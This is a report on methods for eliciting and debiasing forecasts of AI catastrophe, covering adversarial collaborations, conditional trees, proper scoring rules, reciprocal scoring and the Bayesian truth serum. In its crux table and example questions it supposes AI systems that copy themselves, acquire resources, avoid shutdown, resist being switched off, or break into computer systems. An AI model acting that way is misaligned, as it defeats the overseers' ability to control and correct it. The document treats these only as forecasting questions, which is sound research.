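The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into 33 questions that took each participant about ten minutes and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The table shows the medians for five events, with the sceptics' figure first. The likelihood ratios compare the odds of catastrophe after the event with the odds at the start of the project.

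| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 10 / 1 |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% | 10 / 1.2 |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 6% | 1 / 0.2 |
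| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 40% | 2 / 2 |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% / 25% | 0.10% / 25% | 1 / 1 |

These ratios are rough, because the medians in a row may come from different people. They still count against the idea that the sceptics would dismiss any bad news about AI, since two of the events would multiply their odds by ten. But it is easy to promise a large update after an event one considers very unlikely, and only the sceptics' answers after such an event would show whether they meant it.

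Most participants would update their beliefs much more if people like themselves changed their minds than if the other side's experts did. This could reflect group loyalty. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trust the reasoning of people like themselves, and so would see their change of mind as a sign of surprising new information. The project could not distinguish between these explanations.

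The first crux in the table was the best for reducing disagreement. For example, a sceptical participant with the alias Blake gave catastrophe a probability of 0.2%, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael gave 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers made the finding, Yael's probability would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would hardly move, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

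Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the organisers combined into 22%. The gap they should then expect is:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

That is about one point, or 5%, smaller than before. But with Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, so it narrows only if the finding is less likely than she thinks. The narrowing would also come from Yael growing less worried when nothing happened, rather than from both of them moving toward each other.

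Participants also answered a slightly different version of this question in about ten minutes. In that version, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe after the finding was 0.25% instead of 1%, so the implied likelihood ratio was 2.5 instead of 10. A researcher relating these ratios to attitudes would need to ask for each one more than once, because noise could otherwise hide any effect of feeling.

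Progress in mathematics was a weak crux. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant would put it at 20%. Based on these answers, the AI-produced solution to a Millennium Prize Problem that OpenAI published in September 2026 should have done very little to settle the argument.

### Explanations for the lasting disagreement

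Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the two sides had misunderstood each other. They asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each side's summaries of the other's arguments largely matched what the other side had written. Concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard. This is moderate evidence against a misunderstanding, although a person can repeat an argument accurately without thinking hard about whether it is right.

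Different expectations about the years up to 2030 also explained little of the disagreement, with any single crux accounting for roughly 5% to 10%. This is partly because people's estimates should already reflect what they expect to learn, as with the Harvard lecture. If a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% had more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, that alone would bring the average of her later estimates above 0.1%, so even an open-minded sceptic can't expect to be persuaded.

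The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields would probably exist by 2100 (sceptics 90%, concerned group 88%). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the sceptics' median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

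A general liking for AI does not easily explain these answers. Someone who calls AI safe because they like it has little reason to give it a 30% chance of eventually ruining the world. Several sceptics also described a 1% risk as high. However, people might dread distant events less, so feelings could still have affected the concerned group's estimates for this century more than their estimates for the next thousand years.

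Rosenberg and colleagues found that much of the disagreement came from broader beliefs. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they gave such arguments more weight. Both starting points rest on real history, and neither side could show that its own was the right comparison.

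Temperament may also play a part. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggests they may be more conscientious. The project recorded priors and something close to likelihood ratios, but it did not measure feelings about AI, so its data cannot be used to test whether the ratios depended on those feelings.

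Adversarial collaborations often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in other fields whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which a single probability would not record.

### Conditional trees

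Asking everyone about the same events can miss what they disagree about, because people may break the problem down in different ways. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes this criticism of the 2023 project and suggests taking another person's breakdown and filling in one's own probabilities.

McCaslin and colleagues developed conditional trees, in which each person breaks down the question in their own way. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewee then named an event, such as a serious accident by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. Assuming that event had happened, the interviewee named another for around 2050, and so on. Each branch of the resulting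 tree ends in a new probability of extinction.

The team turned these events into 75 precise questions and ranked them by how much each answer would be expected to change a forecaster's belief. They began with a standard measure of uncertainty:

uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of extinction. The measure is 0 when someone is certain and 1 when p is 50%. Owen's 20% chance of catastrophe gives 0.7219. Learning the answer to his crux would move him to either 30% or 17.5%. His expected uncertainty would then be 0.7115, so the answer would remove about 1.4% of his uncertainty on average. A terrifying event that has almost no chance of happening scores close to zero, because he will probably learn nothing from the question.

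Eight superforecasters, who on average put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, gave quick forecasts on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each question. McCaslin and colleagues then selected a shorter list for longer forecasts, of about 20 minutes per question. They used popular AI questions from two forecasting websites for comparison.

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
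| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems in a country stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% |
| The best question from the forecasting websites | 0.28% |

Among questions about events up to 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later events they were eleven times as informative, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.10).

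The comparison favoured the interview questions, because the team had selected many of them for scoring well in the quick forecasts, some of which came from the same eight people, but had chosen the website questions for popularity. A fairer trial would screen both sets the same way. Opinions also varied so much that one enthusiastic forecaster could raise a question's rank, and at least one person learned little or nothing from every question.

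The quick screening worked poorly for experts. To check it, the team included a question chosen at random from the low-scoring half, about AI making purchases by itself. The 11 concerned experts in the later survey ranked it second among the questions for 2030. The method is also expensive, and many experts who enjoyed the interviews were reluctant to do the forecasting afterwards.

A high score means that people expect a question's answer to change their minds, which does not make the answer good evidence. Someone who panics at any news about AI could find every question informative. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), members of the public can forecast extinction, four of the most informative events, and the probability of extinction if each event does or does not happen. With an added question about attitudes to AI, the exercise would collect all three answers needed to look for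 an effect of feeling.

### Judging evidence before seeing the result

People often find fault with a study after seeing that it reaches a conclusion they dislike. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and criticised the methods of the other.

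Forensic scientists have a similar problem, because knowing about a case can influence how they read a fingerprint. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match several years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called it a match. In a 2011 study by Dror and Greg Hampikian, 17 DNA analysts examined a sample from a rape case without knowing its history. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that the suspect could not be excluded, but only one of the 17 agreed.

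These studies were small, but they helped make the case for a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners first record what they see in the trace from the crime scene. They then look at the suspect's sample and note any change they make to their first description. They receive other information about the case as late as possible, if they need it at all.

A researcher could adapt this to evidence about AI, such as a test of whether a model resists being switched off:

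1. Record each person's attitude to AI and their probability of catastrophe.
2. Describe how the test works, but not who ran it or what happened.
3. Ask how probable each possible result would be if the world were heading for catastrophe, and if it were not.
4. Reveal the result and ask for a new probability.
5. Reveal who ran the test, and let people revise their answers and explain why.

Suppose Ruth says at the third step that the model has a 60% chance of resisting if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. When she learns that the model did resist, she calls the test worthless. She may have noticed a real flaw, but she now has to explain why she did not see it when she read the method. The last step matters because the source of a result affects how much weight it deserves. An AI company that reports a failure of its own model is more credible than a rival that reports the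 same failure.

The procedure doesn't work for events that everyone has heard about, such as the Hugging Face hack. People may also guess the result from the topic, and a person who already fears AI may feel dread even while reading the description of the method. Conditional forecasts avoid the first problem because nobody knows the result yet. The 2023 participants could compare their stated likelihood ratios with how they actually update by 2030.

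### Considering the opposite

People can also correct how they read evidence by imagining that it had come out the other way. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people evaluating research on the death penalty whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Most people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing to do differently. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result.

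The same exercise can reduce anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less influenced by a suggested number after listing reasons why it might be wrong. Someone about to write 2% for extinction because it is near the bottom of the scale could first list reasons why 2% might be too high and reasons why it might be too low. It is important to ask everyone for both, because asking only for reasons to worry would push estimates up.

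Asking for a long list can backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to think of ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable, apparently because they found the task hard and concluded that there were few alternatives. Asking Ruth for ten routes to catastrophe could similarly reassure her if she struggled to think of them.

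The problem the exercise corrects may also be less common than the 1979 experiment suggests. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reports that people rarely moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one after seeing mixed evidence. Others who seemed to polarise had started out neutral and only formed a moderate opinion.

### Tests of the analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the US Central Intelligence Agency. Analysts list every plausible explanation, mark how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and reject those with the most evidence against them. This resembles asking for likelihood ratios, because analysts have to consider how well the evidence fits explanations they don't favour. But the usual marks of "consistent" and "inconsistent"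 leave out most of the information about how strong the evidence is. Evidence can be consistent with two explanations and still be ten times more probable under one of them.

The method has done poorly in experiments. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced the tendency to favour an early hypothesis, but only among people with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami asked intelligence analysts to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each of several tribes, using statistical clues that determined the correct answers. Analysts trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their estimates were slightly less accurate and less consistent than those of untrained colleagues.

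Mandel and colleagues then adjusted the analysts' probabilities so that each person's answers added up to 100%, and averaged them across people. This reduced the average error by 61% without requiring the analysts to learn anything or try to be less biased. It is harder to count on such a gain for AI risk, because people's errors may all be in the same direction and nobody knows the correct probability.

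## Scoring rules, incentives and group procedures

Recording priors and likelihood ratios separately is useful only if people report what they believe. A campaigner who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% might write 20% because he wants governments to act. An AI company's employee with the same belief might write 1% to protect her employer. Political scientists call this expressive responding, which means answering a factual question in a way that supports one's side. If dread has made Owen sincerely believe his 43%, he is not responding expressively.

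Paying for accuracy should work better on the campaigner than on Owen. The campaigner already has an honest answer and can give it once exaggerating costs him money. Owen thinks 43% is his most accurate answer, so payment will change it only if he thinks harder and the extra thought corrects for his dread.

### Payment and partisan gaps in surveys

Most research on expressive responding concerns American politics. Supporters of the president's party tend to rate the economy more highly than opponents do. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether people believe such answers. In 2004 and 2008 they asked Americans factual questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and paid a random subset of respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's party minus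 the percentage that erred against it. Payment reduced this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1.

In 2008 another group was asked to answer as accurately as possible but was not offered money. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for people eligible for payment and 9.9 for people who received neither the request nor the offer of payment. Pollsters could add such a request to surveys about AI at almost no cost. But each group had only 200 to 250 people, and the effect of the request just misses significance on an ordinary two-tailed test.

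Some of these people may have lied until they were paid to answer correctly. Others may have guessed lazily, like a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and assumes it is high because a Republican is president. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found more evidence of guessing when they also paid people for answering "don't know". Prior and colleagues report that, in that study, paying for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by slightly more than half, and paying for "don't know" cut it further. Evidently, many people had been favouring their party on questions they knew they couldn't answer.

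Later studies found smaller effects. Across 44 American studies, payment and similar treatments reduced the partisan gap by about a quarter on average. Graham and Yair (2023) note that expressive responding appears on some topics but not others. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* reports that in July 2020, Democrats and Republicans still disagreed about Covid-19 even when wrong answers cost them money. The review *Partisan Bias in Surveys* concludes that partisan gaps often don't reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that it is hard to tell what they do reflect.

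The experiment most like a forecast of AI risk found no clear effect of paying people for correct forecasts. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the political scientist Matthew Graham asked more than 2,500 Americans to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet published. Republicans' forecasts were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats'. Among people who could earn $2 for a correct forecast, the gap was 0.38, and chance could explain the difference between the two gaps. The people offered money apparently tried harder, since they spent longer on the questions and looked up more information. The parties still disagreed about as much, which suggests that most of the disagreement was sincere.

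None of these experiments asked about AI. A researcher could adapt Graham's design by asking how likely certain events are within a year, such as an AI agent breaking into a government computer system, and paying a random half of the participants for accuracy. If payment shrank the gap between the answers of people who like AI and people who dislike it, some unpaid participants had been guessing or giving answers to support their side. If it didn't, participants probably believed their answers, but feelings could still have shaped those beliefs.

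### Why the quadratic score rewards honesty

Paying for a correct answer is simple when the answer is a number like the unemployment rate. With a probability, an organiser needs a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best expected score by stating their true probability. The best-known one is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score:

penalty = (reported probability − outcome)²

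The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects this penalty:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. For the campaigner who believes the probability is 5%, the expected penalty for an honest report is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Reporting 20% instead adds 0.15² = 0.0225, for a total of 0.07.

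The squaring is essential. If the penalty were just the distance between the report and the outcome, the campaigner would expect to lose 0.095 by reporting 5% and only 0.05 by reporting 0%, so he would do best to say that the catastrophe was impossible.

A proper rule removes the financial reason to lie, but other reasons may outweigh the money. Suppose an organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the penalty. If the campaigner believes 5% but reports 20%, his expected payment falls by only $2.25, and he may accept that loss to warn people about the risk.

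The quadratic score also gives only a weak incentive to report very small probabilities accurately. Someone who believes 0.1% and reports 1% exaggerates the risk tenfold, but on the same $100 scale this adds less than a cent to her expected penalty. A logarithmic score works better here. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Under this score, her exaggeration adds about 1/14 as much to the expected penalty as the campaigner's does, compared with about 1/280 under the quadratic score. The drawback is that anyone who reports 0% for an event that happens receives an infinite penalty.

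Neither rule works for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect or pay the money. Forecasters can be paid only if humanity survives, and in that case the quadratic penalty is q², which is lowest at zero. Even someone 99% sure of extinction would earn the most by reporting 0%.

Distant dates cause a milder problem. At 5% interest, $100 paid at the end of 2100 is worth about $2.70 today, so exaggerating would cost the campaigner about 6 cents, and he would probably die before the payment was due. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, and recommend also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements.

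### Reciprocal scoring

In the method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), an organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully and get close to the truth, her best strategy is to do the same research and report her own best estimate.

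The argument needs several assumptions. If everyone expects everyone else to be lazy, they can all write down an obvious number, such as zero, and collect their prizes. To rule this out, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know it, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. In their mathematical model, each forecaster's information may be wrong by chance, but not in any particular direction.

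Forecasters may also leave out anything they think the other team won't know. Large teams reduce this problem for public information. If each of the other team's 50 members has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can safely use it. Large teams don't help with secrets, so someone who has tested an unreleased AI model would still have a financial reason to ignore what she saw.

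To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities that would be known at the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for being closest to the outcomes, and another for being closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a draw for the same prizes, whatever they answered. The table gives the median error in standard deviations relative to the control group's average; lower numbers are better.

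| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error of the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reward for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central estimates, rewarding people for predicting the panel worked as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcomes, but it worked slightly worse for the whole range (p = 0.03). Either reward helped less than being a superforecaster did, although the 17 superforecasters typically spent over two hours on the survey and everyone else about 40 minutes.

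This is good evidence that people become more accurate when they predict the answers of an accurate panel. It provides little evidence about forecasts of extinction, because nobody knows whether the panel is accurate on that question. Few people have strong feelings about next month's temperature, so the result also doesn't show whether the method works on questions where they do.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies or policy combinations would affect US deaths from Covid-19. The teams converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues consider sensible in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt.

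That study avoided a problem with conditional forecasts. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths if the government requires them, because governments are more likely to do so when an epidemic is severe. Similarly, a forecaster might give catastrophe a high probability if governments ban advanced AI, because only something alarming would make them do it. Asking her to assume that the policy starts immediately, with everything else unchanged, comes closer to isolating the policy's effect.

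Reciprocal scoring can't detect a feeling that both teams share. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1:49, but dread makes every forecaster triple the odds. They all believe the chance is about 6%, predict that the other team will say the same, and receive perfect scores. A forecaster who noticed the dread and corrected for it would lose money by reporting 2%. If enthusiasm for AI had instead made everyone divide the odds by three, the teams could have agreed just as easily on about 0.7%.

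Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on other subjects and have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* notes that scoring people on how well they predict others' forecasts identifies skill almost as well as scoring their own forecasts against results. This works because the crowd is usually fairly accurate. If the crowd is wrong, the highest scores go to the people who best predict its mistake.

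### The Bayesian truth serum and choice-matching

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Part of the score depends on how accurate these predictions are. The rest depends on whether the person's own answer is more common than people predicted:

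score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, which multiplies the n predictions together and takes the nth root. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose a survey asks whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is above 5%. People whose honest answer is yes expect 60% of respondents to say yes, while people whose honest answer is no expect 30%. The table shows the scores each group should expect if everyone else answers honestly and the share of yes answers matches that group's prediction.

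| True opinion | Score for answering "above 5%" | Score for answering "5% or below" |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| 5% or below | −0.21 | 0.17 |

Both do best by telling the truth, because each expects the other side to underestimate how common their own opinion is.

The proof requires many respondents who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and draw the same conclusion from holding the same opinion. People who argue about AI may not meet these conditions. In the 2022 tournament, those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

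In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tested the method by asking more than 2,000 psychologists about bad research practices. They told some that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the truth serum. In that group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Being told that a formula rewards honesty may have caused this difference, whether or not the formula works. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which the truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest.

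A related method uses the same two questions to look for the correct answer. Many Americans wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it isn't also know that many others will get it wrong, so when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, "no" is more common than they predict. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy found that choosing the answer that was more common than predicted led to about a fifth fewer errors than choosing the majority's answer. The method corrects a popular mistake if a minority knows the truth and knows it is a minority, but in the argument about AI both sides may believe they are that minority.

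Choice-matching also combines an answer with a prediction of how others will answer, but part of each person's score comes from the predictions made by everyone who chose the same answer. If Ruth thinks the probability is 5% or below, she expects people who agree with her to predict best how others will answer, so she wants to be in their group, and she can join it by answering honestly. Cvitanić and others proved in 2019 that this works if, among other things, people start with the same beliefs about how many respondents hold each opinion. Karger and colleagues cite the proof but no experiment.

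Both methods are designed to catch the campaigner, who says 20% but believes 5%. They can't correct Owen, because he believes what he says. If the same frightening film led everyone in a survey to believe the probability was above 5%, they could all answer honestly and their scores wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's method

Groups can also improve their estimates by exchanging information, although discussion may lead people to defer to whoever is most senior or confident. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. A coordinator then sends everyone the group's median and an anonymous summary of their reasons, and the experts revise their answers. After a few rounds, the coordinator usually reports the final median.

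In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of individual first answers in 12 studies and less accurate in 2. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and less accurate in 1. But agreement among the experts in a Delphi group isn't a sign of accuracy, since people may move towards the median just because it is the median.

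The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", allows more conversation. Participants research a question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. They then see everyone's answers without names, discuss the differences without having to agree, and privately give a second estimate. The organiser averages these second estimates. In a 2018 test with questions about the Great Barrier Reef, Victoria Hemming and colleagues found that discussion generally improved the estimates and that the group's average beat most individuals.

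Group discussion helps when somebody knows a relevant fact or spots a mistake. If everyone in the group dreads AI, they may have many good arguments for concern, but there may be nobody who wants to look for flaws in them.

Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, an expert gives a range that she is 90% sure contains the right answer. About 18 out of 20 such ranges should contain the right answer. If only 10 do, she is badly overconfident and receives almost no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges receive more weight, because a correct range can still be too wide to be useful.

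In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting on 33 earlier studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of the known-answer questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did better on calibration alone.

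Cooke's method has an advantage over the others because it compares experts' forecasts with outcomes instead of with each other. It can therefore reveal a feeling that all the experts share, such as dread that makes them overestimate AI accidents, but only if the feeling also affects their answers to questions the organiser can check.

### From short-run accuracy to AI catastrophe

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu report in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that people who have been accurate about geopolitical events tend to remain accurate about them. It is much less clear that people who are well calibrated about next year are also well calibrated about an AI catastrophe by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to long-run estimates of risk, so giving the more accurate participants extra weight would probably have changed the group's estimates very little.

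Testing how well people forecast rare events takes many questions. Suppose Ruth gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events whose true probability is 3%. On average, three of them will happen. But there is about a 19% chance that at most one will, in which case her forecasts will look fine even though she underestimates such risks threefold. It would take many hundreds of events to tell whether a forecaster who says 0.1% is right or should have said 1%.

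The questions also have to involve the same kind of reasoning. A forecaster may predict benchmark scores well because she understands trends in computing power, but have no idea how governments would respond to an AI that resisted being switched off. Better questions would ask about smaller harms and failures of control, such as how many companies will report a break-in by AI agents next year. If Owen's dread inflates his estimates generally, his forecasts for these events should be too high.

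Good results on such questions would be some evidence that he isn't exaggerating, but his dread might affect only his estimates for extinction. If the events to which he gave 40% happened only 20% of the time, it would be a mistake simply to halve his 43%, because he might have been wrong about how often companies report break-ins and right about how hard advanced AI would be to control.

### A combined procedure

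An organiser could combine these methods, since each addresses a different fault. A panel should include people who like AI and people who dislike it, and the organiser should measure their attitudes at the start.

| Step | Fault it addresses | Fault that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for each probability in two formats, and for priors and likelihood ratios separately | Numbers that depend on the scale; hidden differences in how people read evidence | A prior that came from a feeling |
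| Ask people to be accurate, and pay for forecasts due within a year using a proper scoring rule | Cheering for a side and careless guessing | Sincere errors that effort doesn't correct |
| Collect private estimates, hold an anonymous discussion, and collect private estimates again | Missing information and deference to prominent people | Assumptions that nobody in the group questions |
| For distant dates, ask for each person's own probability and for a prediction of another panel's median, and pay for the prediction | Lack of effort when no outcome will arrive in time | Feelings common to both panels |
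| Publish the average with equal weights and with weights based on short-run accuracy | Influence of badly calibrated people | Skill that doesn't carry over to catastrophe |

The fourth step requires two numbers because a person's prediction and belief can differ. Owen might believe 43% and correctly predict that the other panel's median will be 4%. If the organiser recorded only the prediction, the results would omit Owen's own view. But the payment gives him no direct reason to be honest about his own probability, so an organiser with a large panel could apply the truth serum to that answer.

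The other panel should also be mixed. People who dislike AI would then have to predict what people who like it will conclude, and vice versa, which might lead both groups to consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. The organiser should publish separate medians for the two groups. If the medians are close, differences in attitude explain little of the disagreement within the panel. If they are far apart, feelings may be distorting the estimates, or people may like or dislike AI because of how dangerous they believe it is.

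Even a mixed panel shares some feelings about extinction. Nearly everyone dreads it, which could push all the estimates up. Few people enjoy imagining it, and a reluctance to think about it could push all the estimates down. Rewards based on agreement would not reveal either effect, and outcomes will not reveal it in time to be useful.

The steps might also interfere with one another. People who compete for prizes may keep their best arguments to themselves during the discussion, so the organiser should reward useful explanations too. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but not the whole combination on AI risk. They could start with AI questions that will be resolved within a year and that people feel strongly about, such as job losses or deaths in driverless car accidents. If they randomly assigned some panels to the full procedure and others to a single plain question,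 they could see whether the extra work made forecasts more accurate, and whether it weakened the link between forecasters' errors and their attitudes to AI.
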